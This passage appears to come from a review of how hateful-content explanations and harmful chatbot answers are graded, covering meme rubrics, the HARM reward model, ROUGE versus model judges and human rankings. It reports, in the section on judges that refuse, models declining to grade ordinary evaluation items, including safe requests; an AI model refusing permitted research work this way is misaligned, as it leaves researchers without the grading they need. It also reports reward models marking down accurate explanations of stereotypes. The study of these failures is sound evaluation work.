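The students and both judges recognised that the untrained model wrote clearly but reasoned badly, which a single overall score would have hidden. However, scores on the other three dimensions rise together and stay within half a point of each other for every rater. At the level of whole systems, the rubric seems to distinguish two qualities, readability and correctness, rather than four.

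Xu and colleagues also tested a version with only the background training, and its averages fell between those of the other two versions on every dimension and for every rater. Across all twelve averages, GPT-5 differed from the students by a mean of 0.16 points and GPT-4o mini by 0.33. GPT-4o mini was especially generous on soundness, at 0.54 to 0.69 points above the students' scores. This fits the ExPO-HM results, where GPT-5's scores were also closer to people's. A team that wants to know whether explanations are good enough, and not just which system is better, has some reason to prefer the stronger judge.

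The human validation covered only three systems, all versions of one model, with large differences between the untrained version and the others. Xu and colleagues report neither how far the students agreed with each other nor how well the judges matched them on individual explanations. They also prompt the judges to assess whether the reasoning fits the meme's content, but supply only the reference and the explanation, so the judges have to infer the content from those. The prompt leaves out the system's verdict, which removes one direct cue, but an explanation that describes nothing hateful will still contradict the reference and lose marks.

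Xu and colleagues did give the judges the picture in a separate comparison of 100 hateful memes. It compared the background explanations they had generated for training with explanations that GPT-4o wrote directly. The judges preferred the training explanations more than 80% of the time for both informativeness and consistency with the reference, and two students' preferences showed the same trend. Like the ExPO-HM check, this was a choice between two systems with a clear winner.

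Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, designed their rubric around the hard step in judging memes, which is working out what the image and caption mean together. They built 1,630 image-and-caption pairs in which neither part is harmful alone, and included harmless versions with explanations of why they are harmless. One of the pairs shows a printer producing banknotes under the words "look like a million bucks", which can be read as promoting counterfeiting.

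The rubric gives 0 to 3 points each for identifying the right details in the picture, identifying the right words, connecting the two, and naming the mechanism of harm. A fifth item gives 1 point if the explanation supports the system's own verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. This separates detection from explanation more cleanly than the prompt in *ExPO-HM* does. One system called the banknote picture a message of "financial empowerment" and judged it benign. Its reasoning supports its verdict, so it should get the point for the fifth item, but it misses the mechanism of harm entirely.

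GPT-5.4-mini applied the rubric to explanations from six open models on 96 test pairs. At least 87.5% of the explanations scored 2 or more for describing the picture and the words. For the mechanism of harm, the share ranged from 52.1% to 76.0%, depending on the model and prompt. The models usually identified the printer, the money and the phrase but failed to connect them. A developer can use these separate scores to see what needs fixing, which an average of 5 out of 10 would not show.

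The dimensions also showed where training helped. Saha and colleagues trained three models with a reward for correct verdicts, then added a reward for sound reasoning, scored by a small language model. They kept GPT-5.4-mini as the judge so that the models would not be tested by the scorer that had trained them. The added reward raised the average score for naming the mechanism by 0.10 to 0.19 points out of 3. Even the largest gain amounts to only about 18 points across 96 explanations, but all three models improved.

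Saha and colleagues did not have people score the systems' explanations, so the percentages above rest on GPT-5.4-mini's judgments alone. They did have two people correct 330 of the references, which three models had drafted and a fourth had merged. They measured agreement by comparing the two corrected texts and got a BERTScore of 0.86. But both people started from the same draft, and the references average about 115 words, so the two could disagree about the target, change one word each, and still produce nearly identical texts. The score therefore doesn't establish that they agreed about the harm.

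### References written by models, and panels of judges

As those references show, one way around HatReD's brevity is to have models write longer ones. *AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses no human references. For each meme, three model agents write an analysis of the harm, and a fourth combines the best parts or writes a new answer if none is reasonable. Another agent then scores the system under test against the result, from 1 to 10. Average scores for 11 models ranged from 4.13 for an early Qwen model to 7.44 for Step-1o, with GPT-4o just behind at 7.38.

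This makes it easy to test systems on new memes, which appear too quickly for human annotators to keep up with. AdamMeme even creates its own by rewriting the captions of existing memes to find versions that a system explains less well. But nobody knows whether the reference is right. If all the agents miss an allusion, a system that catches it will lose marks. The agents also write a new reference for each rewritten caption, so a score could fall because the system failed or because the reference got worse.

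In *MemeArena*, the same team (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the influence of any single model by using four judges from different companies: GPT-4o, Gemini 2, Step-1o and a Qwen model. Fifteen systems explain each meme from the viewpoints of three imagined people, one with a background closely related to the meme, one with a loosely related background and one who came across it by chance. A health-policy expert, for example, might see a joke about official mask advice as an attack on public health, while another viewer might find it merely silly.

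The panel then writes a shared guideline, starting from one judge's answer. In each round, a randomly chosen judge revises the guideline using another model's analysis. The judges then compare explanations in pairs, with the guideline as the reference. Their criteria include penalties for false background information and unnecessary detail, so an explanation can't win simply by covering every possibility, as it might under the rubric in *ExPO-HM*.

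Chen and colleagues report that the judges are consistent with each other and close to human preferences. Their consistency is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share a guideline that they wrote together, just as the five judges of ExPO-HM shared HatReD's references. If the guideline is wrong about a meme, adding judges will not correct the error. The four judges are also among the fifteen systems being ranked, and their answers helped to shape the guideline. Judges are not allowed to revise it using their own analysis, which limits their ability to favor themselves, but a system whose ideas are already in the guideline still has an advantage.

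## HARM: evaluators that prefer explanations without the stereotype

The judges in the meme studies mostly worked from references that already stated the insult. Reward models, which learn from human preferences, usually have no reference, and part of their training favours harmless answers. An explanation of a hateful post may have to state the stereotype to show why the post is hateful, and a grader that marks down offensive wording will then score the better explanation lower.

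*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to score two explanations of a joke about a pastor who was bad at slang because he took "I feel you" too literally. One missed the point, calling the joke harmless wordplay, and scored 0.151. The other pointed out that the joke relies on a stereotype of clergy as sexual predators, and scored 0.043.

They argue that reward models and model judges generally behave this way, and they trained a new reward model, HARM (Hate-Aware Reward Model), to correct it. Their test assumes that explanations written with more human context are better, but people ranking the explanations agreed only somewhat more than half the time.

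### Three tiers of context

The explanations come from SBIC-Explain, a dataset that Vecchi and colleagues built on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Four open models (Qwen3, Phi-4, Falcon-3 and Gemma-3, with 10 to 27 billion parameters) each wrote three explanations for 30,899 posts, or 370,788 in all. The prompt always asked for a concise explanation of why the post is or is not offensive. The tiers differ in what else it contained:

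- Tier 1: only the post
- Tier 2: the post and a statement that people consider it offensive, or that they don't
- Tier 3: the same, plus the target group and the stereotype that the corpus's annotators had written down

A tier 2 prompt gives the model the verdict, but the model has to find the reason itself. With this prompt, Phi-4 wrote that the pastor joke mocks religious figures as out of touch with modern language. A tier 3 prompt also gives the annotators' reason, so the model only has to put it into sentences. Vecchi and colleagues therefore expect tier 3 explanations to be best and tier 1 explanations worst for offensive posts. Inoffensive posts have no stereotype to add to the prompt, so the researchers treat tiers 2 and 3 as equal for these posts, and both as better than tier 1.

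This expectation fails when the annotation is wrong. In one post, a Hmong American customer asks for film-themed stamps, but the clerk pushes Chinese New Year stamps across the counter and says thank you in Chinese. According to the tier 3 explanation, the post spreads the stereotype that Asian people don't assimilate, but the customer was complaining about that stereotype.

### What people preferred

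Vecchi and colleagues asked three crowdworkers per post to rank the three explanations for each of 200 posts by faithfulness, meaning how true each was to the post rather than to the model's reasoning. Many workers showed signs of inattention, such as finishing faster than anyone could read. After filtering, 343 of the 600 rankings remained, an average of fewer than two per post.

The mean ranks were 2.18 for tier 1, 1.99 for tier 2 and 1.82 for tier 3, where 1 is best. The differences are statistically significant but small, since random ranking would give every tier a mean of 2. On offensive posts, workers preferred tier 3 to tier 2 in 59% of cases and tier 3 to tier 1 in 60%, but they preferred tier 2 to tier 1 in only 48%. The full expected order appeared in 21% of rankings for these posts, compared with 17% by chance.

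The real preference could be stronger, because any careless workers who got through the filter would pull these figures towards 50%. The study reports no inter-annotator agreement, so the size of that effect is unknown. The instructions, however, may have inflated the preference. They defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately points out the offensive content and gave a stereotype as an example, which closely matches tier 3.

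### How the graders ranked the tiers

The table shows how often each grader gave the higher tier the higher score. URM is another open reward model, and the figures for model judges are averages over four judges. The last column covers only offensive posts.

| | Tier 2 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 1 | Tier 3 over tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| URM | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
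| ArmoRM | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| HARM | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Human raters | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The results for URM and ArmoRM are the best evidence for the paper's claim. Both produce scores with many decimal places, so ties should be very rare, and a grader with no preference would score each tier higher on about 50% of posts. ArmoRM scored tier 2 above tier 3 on about 72% of offensive posts and URM on about 77%, while people tended to prefer tier 3. Length probably isn't the reason, because the explanations in the two tiers average 103 and 100 words.

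The two reward models also scored tier 3 below tier 1 on most of the offensive posts. ArmoRM scored tier 3 higher in 34% of these comparisons and URM in 25%, compared with 60% for people. On inoffensive posts, where tier 3 adds no stereotype, both models scored it higher in about 64%.

### Ties in the judges' scores

The judges' figures look even worse, but they can't be interpreted the same way. Each judge gave each explanation a whole number from 1 to 5, without writing any reasoning first. Vecchi and colleagues counted a comparison as correct only if the higher tier had the higher number. They acknowledge in an appendix that this made every tie an error, but they don't report there how many ties there were.

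A judge with no preference could score 0.11. Suppose it gives a 4 to 88% of explanations and a 5 to the other 12%, regardless of tier. The chance that tier 3 gets a 5 and tier 2 gets a 4 is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.11. The reverse is equally likely, and the remaining 79% of comparisons are ties. If there were no ties, a score of 0.11 would mean that the judge preferred tier 2 in 89% of cases. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities and with anything in between.

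Ties probably account for much of the result. The judges also did badly on inoffensive posts, where they scored tier 2 above tier 1 in only 18% to 31% of comparisons, depending on the judge. The tiers don't differ by a stereotype on those posts, so a bias against stereotypes can't be the reason. If ties were rare, the 0.19 in the table would mean that the judges scored tier 1 above tier 2 about 80% of the time. That would contradict Vecchi and colleagues' reading that the judges score tier 2 highest.

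Giving ties half credit or asking each judge to choose directly between two explanations would have made the judges' figures comparable with the reward models'. Averaging the four judges' scores before comparing tiers would also have broken many ties, but the study averaged their accuracies instead.

The judges were the same four models that wrote the explanations, so a bias towards their own writing could have affected the scores. They are also much weaker than the frontier models of 2026, so their results can't show that a strong judge with a good prompt would mark down the stereotype.

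### Is the offensive wording to blame?

To find out why the scores fell, Vecchi and colleagues ran the explanations through classifiers trained to detect offensive language and negative sentiment in tweets. For tier 3 explanations, the Pearson correlation between score and inoffensiveness was 0.45 for ArmoRM, 0.37 for URM and 0.13 for the judges. Scores were also lower for explanations with more negative sentiment, with correlations of −0.40, −0.43 and −0.19 respectively. The judges' weak correlations are a further reason to doubt that offensive wording explains their results.

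These correlations compare explanations of different posts, and ArmoRM reads the post as well as the explanation. Its tier 3 scores correlated almost as strongly with how inoffensive the post was (0.39) as with how inoffensive the explanation was (0.45). ArmoRM may give lower scores to any text about an offensive post, which would produce the correlation without affecting which of two explanations for the same post scores higher. For URM the gap is wider (0.20 for the post and 0.37 for the explanation), so the explanation's wording seems to matter more. Correlating the change in score between two tiers with the change in the explanation's offensiveness, post by post, would have separated the two effects.

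Vecchi and colleagues also rewrote some explanations by hand to remove the stereotype, and report that ArmoRM's scores rose by 37% on average. They print four examples, with increases of 24%, 33%, 56% and 1,762%. The paper doesn't state how many explanations it averaged, but the three smaller increases average almost 38%, so the reported figure may be based on very few explanations.

Percentages are also a poor way to measure these changes, because the scores have no natural zero. The explanation whose score rose 1,762% started at 0.0015 and gained 0.028, less than the 0.043 gained by the one whose score rose 56%.

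The rewriting changed more than the offensive content. One explanation called a joke about a computer offensive and spelled out why, with some repetition. The rewritten version was shorter and said that the joke "may be considered offensive". ArmoRM could have preferred the rewritten explanations because they were shorter or more cautious. A cleaner test would remove only the words that state the stereotype and keep the tone and length the same.

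Nobody rated the rewritten explanations, and at least one of them, for the stamp story among the four examples, is better than the original. It describes a personal encounter that could involve cultural assumptions. That is vague but much closer to what happened than the original accusation, so ArmoRM was right to score it higher.

### How HARM reweights an existing reward model

ArmoRM gives a text 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence, complexity, truthfulness and safety, then combines them into one. HARM keeps the 19 scores but learns a new way to combine them. If the safety score lowers the combined score of good explanations of hateful posts, HARM can give it less weight or even a negative one.

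HARM has two sets of weights, which Vecchi and colleagues call experts. One is meant for offensive content and the other for inoffensive content. Write v for the list of 19 scores. Each expert s first decides how much of each score to let through:

gₛ = σ(Gₛv) ⊙ v

Gₛ is a learned 19-by-19 table of weights. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, so each of the 19 scores shrinks by its own factor. The expert then adds up the results with another set of learned weights, wₛ:

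rₛ = wₛ · gₛ

A third set of weights, M, decides how much each expert counts for this explanation, and the final score R is a weighted average multiplied by a learned constant β:

(p₁, p₂) = softmax(Mv)

R = β(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂)

Softmax makes p₁ and p₂ positive and add up to 1. During training, an extra term pushes this split to follow the annotators' ratings of how offensive each post is.

HARM learns all these weights from pairs of explanations for the same post, using the Bradley-Terry model. This turns the difference between two scores into the probability that explanation A is better than explanation B:

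P(A better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Loss = −log P(A better than B), summed over all pairs in which A is from the higher tier

If A scores two points above B, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If A scores two points below B, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of explanations in higher tiers and lowers the scores of those in lower tiers.

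HARM adds only 841 trainable parameters to ArmoRM, so training it takes little compute. The experts contribute less than the design suggests. In a ten-fold cross-validation, HARM scored tier 3 above tier 2 in 81% of pairs, compared with 73% for a version with a single weight for each of the 19 scores and 28% for ArmoRM. Leaving out the extra training on offensiveness ratings made no significant difference.

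### What HARM learned

HARM was trained on pairs ordered by tier, not by the crowdworkers' rankings. Its accuracy of 0.79 measures how well it reproduces the tier order on new posts, with explanations by the same four models. The best version was trained only on pairs from tiers 1 and 3. Its training included no direct comparisons between tiers 2 and 3, but the tier 3 explanation was the correct answer in every pair.

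Another version, trained only on tiers 1 and 2, scored tier 3 above tier 2 in 45% of pairs, more often than ArmoRM did. The preference for tier 3 therefore came mostly from training on pairs where tier 3 was labelled the winner, not from a more general lesson about explaining hateful posts.

A grader that always chose tier 3 would get a perfect 1.00 on this test but agree with the crowdworkers on 59% of offensive posts. HARM chose tier 3 79% of the time. If its choices were otherwise unrelated to people's, it would agree with them in 55% of cases (0.79 × 0.59 + 0.21 × 0.41). The same calculation gives 46% for ArmoRM, so on that assumption the 51-point gap between them in the table shrinks to nine points. HARM could do better if it tended to choose tier 2 on the same posts as people did, but its agreement could not exceed 80%. Vecchi and colleagues had the human rankings needed to measure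 the agreement directly, but they don't report it.

It is also unclear which qualities HARM rewards. Its only input is ArmoRM's 19 scores, not the explanation, so it cannot check directly whether the stereotype is the right one. It gives high weights to coherence, helpfulness and complexity, including a complexity score that ArmoRM learned from computer code. Tier 3 explanations are harder to read than the others by most standard readability formulas, so HARM may partly be rewarding dense prose.

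In one of the printed examples, HARM scored a confused explanation above a correct one. The post is a joke about the colour of a painkiller, implying that only white people work. Qwen's tier 3 explanation includes this implication, but its tier 2 explanation misreads the joke as calling people of African descent white. HARM gave the tier 2 explanation 31.1 and the tier 3 explanation 28.0. That difference corresponds to a 96% probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the confused explanation is better.

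Vecchi and colleagues also tested HARM and ArmoRM on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings but no stereotypes, so only tiers 1 and 2 were possible. HARM scored tier 2 higher in 66% of pairs and ArmoRM in 53%. HARM's training evidently carries over at least partly to other posts. It is uncertain whether this makes HARM a better grader, because nobody rated these explanations and the crowdworkers had shown no preference for tier 2 over tier 1 on offensive posts.

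Vecchi and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They call the tier order a diagnostic probe, not error-free truth, and want more validation before anyone uses HARM in a real system. The study gives good evidence that two popular reward models rank these explanations differently from people, but much less reason to use HARM's own scores to compare explanations.

### Other evidence of a penalty

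In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in ten open reward models, including ArmoRM and URM. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words for some groups, such as Jewish and gay people, scored systematically low. In one small model, a plural noun for Black people got −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31.

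Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training taught the models to associate these words with hateful text. This would explain why an explanation loses points for naming a target and a stereotype. But an ethnic group is an odd answer to their question, and a one-word answer gives a model no context to show that the word is harmless. They also found large differences between reward models with similar training, so results for ArmoRM may not apply to other reward models.

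*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared how users and model judges rate refusals, the most sanitised kind of answer. It used nearly 50,000 comparisons in which users of a public website had chosen between two chatbots' answers. When one chatbot refused on ethical grounds, users chose the refusal only 8% of the time. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, chose it 31% of the time, and Llama 3 70B chose it 27% of the time.

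Part of that gap comes from ties, which users declared far more often. GPT-4o gave ethical refusals a loss about as often as users did (50% against 51%), so the extra wins replaced ties. Still, when a chatbot refused for technical reasons, such as having no access to current news, GPT-4o turned more of the users' ties into losses than into wins, so it rated ethical refusals more favorably. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and takes no position on whether users or judges are right. A refusal may well be the best response to a harmful request, but an explanation that leaves out the stereotype has failed at its task.

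Some systems can tell a mention of offensive language from an attack. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems that detect hate speech, using test sentences that included some with a slur but praise for the group. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the others seemed to go by the overall sentiment. The study tested how systems classify sentences, not how they grade explanations, but a judge that goes by overall sentiment should have less trouble with an explanation that quotes a slur to condemn it.

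The meme studies also suggest that evaluators don't always penalize explanations for stating the stereotype. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave higher scores to explanations that identified the insult, as their reference and rubric required. ArmoRM and URM had only a short request to explain why the post is or isn't offensive. Whether the instructions make clear that stating the stereotype is part of the task may matter more than whether the judge is a reward model or a prompted model. No study has tested this by giving the same judge the same explanations with and without such an instruction.

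### Judges that refuse

A judge can also decline to grade at all. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, asked three recent models to judge how well chatbots had responded to safe and unsafe requests in English and ten African languages. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times. These are the shares of judgments on unsafe requests that still failed:

| | English | African languages |
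|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only Claude Fable 5 failed on safe requests, in 3.4% of English cases and 10.8% of non-English cases, and Azime and colleagues stopped testing it early to save money. Refusal therefore depends much more on which model is used than on how recent or capable it is. The unsafe requests covered crime, privacy and other subjects besides hate, so the rates for explanations of hateful posts could be quite different.

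*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with an older model. The judges had to compare how heavily chatbots had censored their answers to 100 sensitive statements, a fifth of them about hate speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt and cited safety. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task, but their agreement with human annotators was low, with a kappa of at most 0.24.

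Refusals are a particular problem because they are unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language and found that the posts the models refused were generally more toxic than average. If judges behave the same way, dropping the refused items leaves a test set of milder posts, and counting each refusal as the lowest score penalises whichever system explained the worst posts most directly. A study that uses a model judge on hateful content needs to report how many judgments failed and for which posts.

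Those are also the posts for which researchers most want an automatic grader. *HARE* (2023), a method for training models to explain hate speech, used GPT-4 instead of human raters to grade its explanations, mainly because the material could be too offensive for them. If a judge refuses to grade the most offensive posts, human raters would have to read them.

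## HarmMetric Eval: word overlap outscores model judges

Overlap metrics always return a score, and in *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) they also separated harmful text from harmless text better than model judges did. The paper compared nearly 20 metrics and judges, and two versions of ROUGE-1 scored highest. They were grading whether a chatbot's answer to a dangerous request was harmful, not whether an explanation of harm was good. The result is strong evidence against preferring model judges for every task, but whether it applies to explanations depends on why word overlap scored higher.

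### Four harmful answers and eight harmless ones

Yang and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request and would really help someone carry it out. Warnings elsewhere in the answer make no difference. For each request they collected a reference, which is itself a harmful answer, along with four other harmful answers and eight harmless ones:

- three safe answers: a refusal, a warning against the plan, and a redirection to something legitimate
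- three irrelevant answers, taken from the references for unrelated requests
- two useless answers: one that only repeats the request, and a "useless affirmation", which agrees to help and then stops

The overlap metrics compare each answer with the reference. The model judges see only the request and the answer. A metric gets full credit for a request only if its lowest score for a harmful answer is higher than its highest score for a harmless one:

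Credit = 1 if min(E(h₁), …, E(h₄)) > max(E(n₁), …, E(n₈))

Score = total credit ÷ N

E is the metric's score for an answer, h₁ to h₄ are the harmful answers, n₁ to n₈ are the harmless ones, and N is the number of requests. Judging by the published scores, a metric gets half credit if a harmful answer ties with an irrelevant or useless one, and no credit if it ties with a safe one.

This test is demanding because a metric must rank all four harmful answers above all eight harmless ones. If it misorders even one of the 32 pairs of a harmful and a harmless answer, it scores zero for that request. Random ordering would succeed on one request in 495. A yes-or-no judge that labels each answer correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve labels right for only 69% of requests (0.97 to the power of 12). A score of 0.75 is therefore compatible with very few mistakes on single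 answers.

### The scores

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.823 |
| METEOR | 0.765 |
| Best GPT-4o judge | 0.750 |
| Best classifier | 0.613 |
| Weakest model judge | 0.507 |
| BLEU | 0.359 |

The paper's text at one point attributes the 0.823 score to a classifier (here, a model fine-tuned to label answers as harmful or harmless), but its table lists that score for ROUGE-1 recall.

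The dataset has a little over 3,500 request-answer pairs, which implies between 270 and 300 requests. METEOR therefore leads the best judge by about four requests, which could easily be chance. ROUGE-1 recall leads it by about 20, so that lead is more likely to be real.

ROUGE had an advantage, though. Yang and colleagues tried 24 versions of it, combining four types of ROUGE with precision, recall or F1, with and without stemming. ROUGE-1 recall's score comes from the same data on which it was the best of the 24, while the judges used prompts from earlier studies. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so a current judge might well beat ROUGE on this test.

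An earlier version of the benchmark, which used two references per request, had lower scores throughout. METEOR led with 0.634, ahead of ROUGE-1 with 0.563 and the best GPT-4o judge with 0.523. The order of the two overlap metrics was different, but both were again ahead of every judge. The earlier version also shows how well each metric ranked the harmful answers above each kind of harmless one:

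| | Refusal | Irrelevant | Repeated request | Useless affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.992 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.895 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no | 0.996 | 0.760 | 0.866 | 0.570 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.991 | 0.296 |
| BLEU | 0.714 | 0.559 | 0.248 | 0.382 |
| BERT similarity | 0.739 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 0.311 |

The model judges did at least as well as METEOR and ROUGE-1 on refusals, better on repeated requests, and about as well on irrelevant answers. Their lower overall scores came almost entirely from useless affirmations.

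### Why the judges failed on useless affirmations

A useless affirmation is a sentence such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it. Under the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o was supposed to count an answer as safe if it agreed to help but contained nothing harmful, and as harmful only if it gave specific details. GPT-4o still often called useless affirmations harmful. In one example from Yang and colleagues, it gave the empty answer the full score of 1.000 and a genuinely harmful answer a lower score.

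If a tie earns half credit, the judge's score of 0.296 on the ten-point scale can't come from ties alone. The judge must have scored the useless affirmation above one or more of the harmful answers for at least 41% of requests.

The judges may have been reacting to the chatbot's willingness to help, which is sensible to measure when studying whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Some of the judges' instructions focused on safety and left out usefulness. Their low scores partly reflect a different definition of harm, but that doesn't explain the low score of the yes-or-no prompt.

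### Why recall works and precision doesn't

ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer, so a ten-word answer can't score above 0.05 against a 200-word reference, whatever it says. A full answer will score much higher even if it is worded differently, partly because any long text contains many common words such as "the" and "you".

Precision is a share of the answer's own words, which favours short answers made of common words. Here are three invented answers, scored against a reference of 200 words:

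| Answer | Words | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content inside a long story | 600 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Warning against the plan | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Useless affirmation | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The harmful answer scores far higher than the others on recall, and precision reverses the whole order. F1 ranks the answers correctly, but the harmful answer's extra length lowers its score so much that it barely beats the warning. Among the 24 versions of ROUGE, recall also did best, followed by F1, and precision did much worse. METEOR weights recall heavily, which helps explain why it also did well.

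Yang and colleagues attribute BLEU's low score to its use of precision, but that can't be the whole reason, because BLEU's brevity penalty would reduce a ten-word answer's score to almost nothing against a 200-word reference. BLEU's reliance on longer runs of words probably matters more. Two full answers to the same request may share few such runs, while a response that repeats the request can share several with a reference that restates the question. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, scored only 0.050 overall in the earlier version of the benchmark.

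Length doesn't explain all of these results. The irrelevant answers are full answers to other requests, so a metric has to reject them by their vocabulary rather than their length, and ROUGE-1 did this about as well as the judges. BERT similarity, which compares one vector for each whole text (unlike BERTScore), rejected every irrelevant answer. But it almost always failed on answers that only repeated the request, because they keep its topic and add nothing.

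### Training a judge on ROUGE scores

Yang and colleagues then tried to fix the judges' weakness. They first wrote a new prompt, HarmJudge, for checking whether any part of the answer is unsafe, relevant and useful. Content doesn't count as useful if it adds nothing to what the request already contains. The judge can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", with "uncertain" meant for content that is unsafe and relevant but may be too vague to help.

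HarmJudge scored 0.786, above METEOR and every other prompted judge but below the two best versions of ROUGE-1. It scored 0.964 on repeated requests but only 0.679 on useless affirmations. More precise instructions reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, on 300 pairs of request and answer. None of the requests was in the benchmark. For 200 of the pairs, the labels came from ROUGE-1 recall. The team ranked a larger collection of answers by this score, kept the top 100 and bottom 100, and converted their scores into target values between 0 and 1. The other 100 pairs had human labels, half harmful and half harmless. If y is the target value, training minimises

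Loss = −[y × log p(yes) + (1 − y) × log p(no)]

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model's answer begins with "yes" or "no". With a target of 0.9, an undecided model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If it gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the loss falls to 0.33.

The resulting model, HarmClassifier, scored 0.896 on the benchmark and 0.967 on useless affirmations. It scored 0.934 on each of the three kinds of safe answer, which suggests that it missed at least one harmful answer for about 7% of requests. If ties earn half credit, a model that made those misses and never called a useless affirmation harmful would score exactly 0.967 on useless affirmations.

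HarmClassifier also has a practical advantage over ROUGE: it needs no reference once it is trained. But two-thirds of its training labels came from ROUGE, which already led this benchmark, so a high score on the same benchmark is weak evidence that it judges better in general. The results also don't separate the effect of the ROUGE labels from the effect of the human labels.

A check against human labels from another benchmark, HarmBench, is more informative. HarmClassifier agreed with people on 82.9% of answers there, HarmBench's own classifier on 82.5%, and LlamaGuard-4, a safety classifier from Meta, on 80.6%. HarmClassifier is about as good as an established classifier on that data, which is impressive after so little training, but it doesn't repeat its large lead on HarmMetric Eval. The comparison did not include ROUGE-1, whose agreement with human judgement of harm remains unknown.

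### Students and models rank harmfulness

HarmMetric Eval's labels mostly follow from how the researchers produced each answer. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used human rankings instead. Seventeen pairs of graduate students gave 60 prompts each to three small models and ranked the three answers from least to most harmful, with a 0 for any harmless answer. Two experts from the research team did the same for 85 of the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then ranked the answers using the same criteria.

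A rank of 1 means "least harmful of three" for one prompt but may mean "the only harmful answer" for another, so the team couldn't use an ordinary rank correlation. They used rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, top two and top three items of two rankings and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the rankings are the same. On the 85 prompts, these were the results:

| | Experts | Students |
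|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The students agreed with the experts more than any model did, but they may have been more careful than typical raters because part of their course grade depended on agreeing with two graders. Sonnet agreed with the students about as well as the experts did, so the evidence that people and models differ is weaker for Sonnet than for Llama. The smaller gaps in the table are uncertain because there were only 85 prompts.

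The models agreed more with each other (0.68 to 0.78) than with the experts, so, as in the meme studies, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. The models also found less harm than the students did. In one case, Llama ranked an answer that only set the scene for a crime as the most harmful of three, above one with practical steps. The students, GPT-4o and Sonnet all ranked it least harmful. Llama's ranking, like the judges' mistakes with useless affirmations, reflected the answer's subject rather than what it would help someone do.

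Asking the models to reason before ranking changed their agreement with the students by at most 0.02 across all the prompts. Newer judges can also disagree with each other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that six models were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

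### Empty explanations and wrong ones

An explanation of why content is harmful can be as empty as a useless affirmation. For example, "This post is hateful because it attacks a group" identifies neither the group nor the attack. This sentence will have low recall against a full-paragraph reference, but a model judge might score it too high. HarmMetric Eval gives researchers a good reason to include such sentences whenever they check a judge.

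The advantage of recall disappears when references are short, as they are in the main hate speech datasets. The reference in the worked BLEU example has ten words. The empty explanation "the post is hateful and offensive" matches two of them, for a recall of 0.2, while the correct paraphrase still gets 0.

Short references also make long texts hard to score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ROUGE-L on answers to factual questions, counting an answer as correct if its F1 was at least 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below that cut-off, whether or not they were true. On 200 answers, ROUGE's agreement with human judgements of correctness was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for GPT-4o mini. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, which exaggerates the gap, but the model judge did better here, whereas word overlap did better in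 HarmMetric Eval.

A bigger problem is that an explanation can be detailed, fluent, on topic and wrong, and HarmMetric Eval contains no harmless answers of this kind. Yang and colleagues' definition would cover them, since it treats a detailed but illogical answer as useless, but the only useless answers in the dataset are repetitions and affirmations. A metric that is somewhat sensitive to length and content can reject those, and it can reject the irrelevant answers by topic alone, so it never has to distinguish true statements from false ones.

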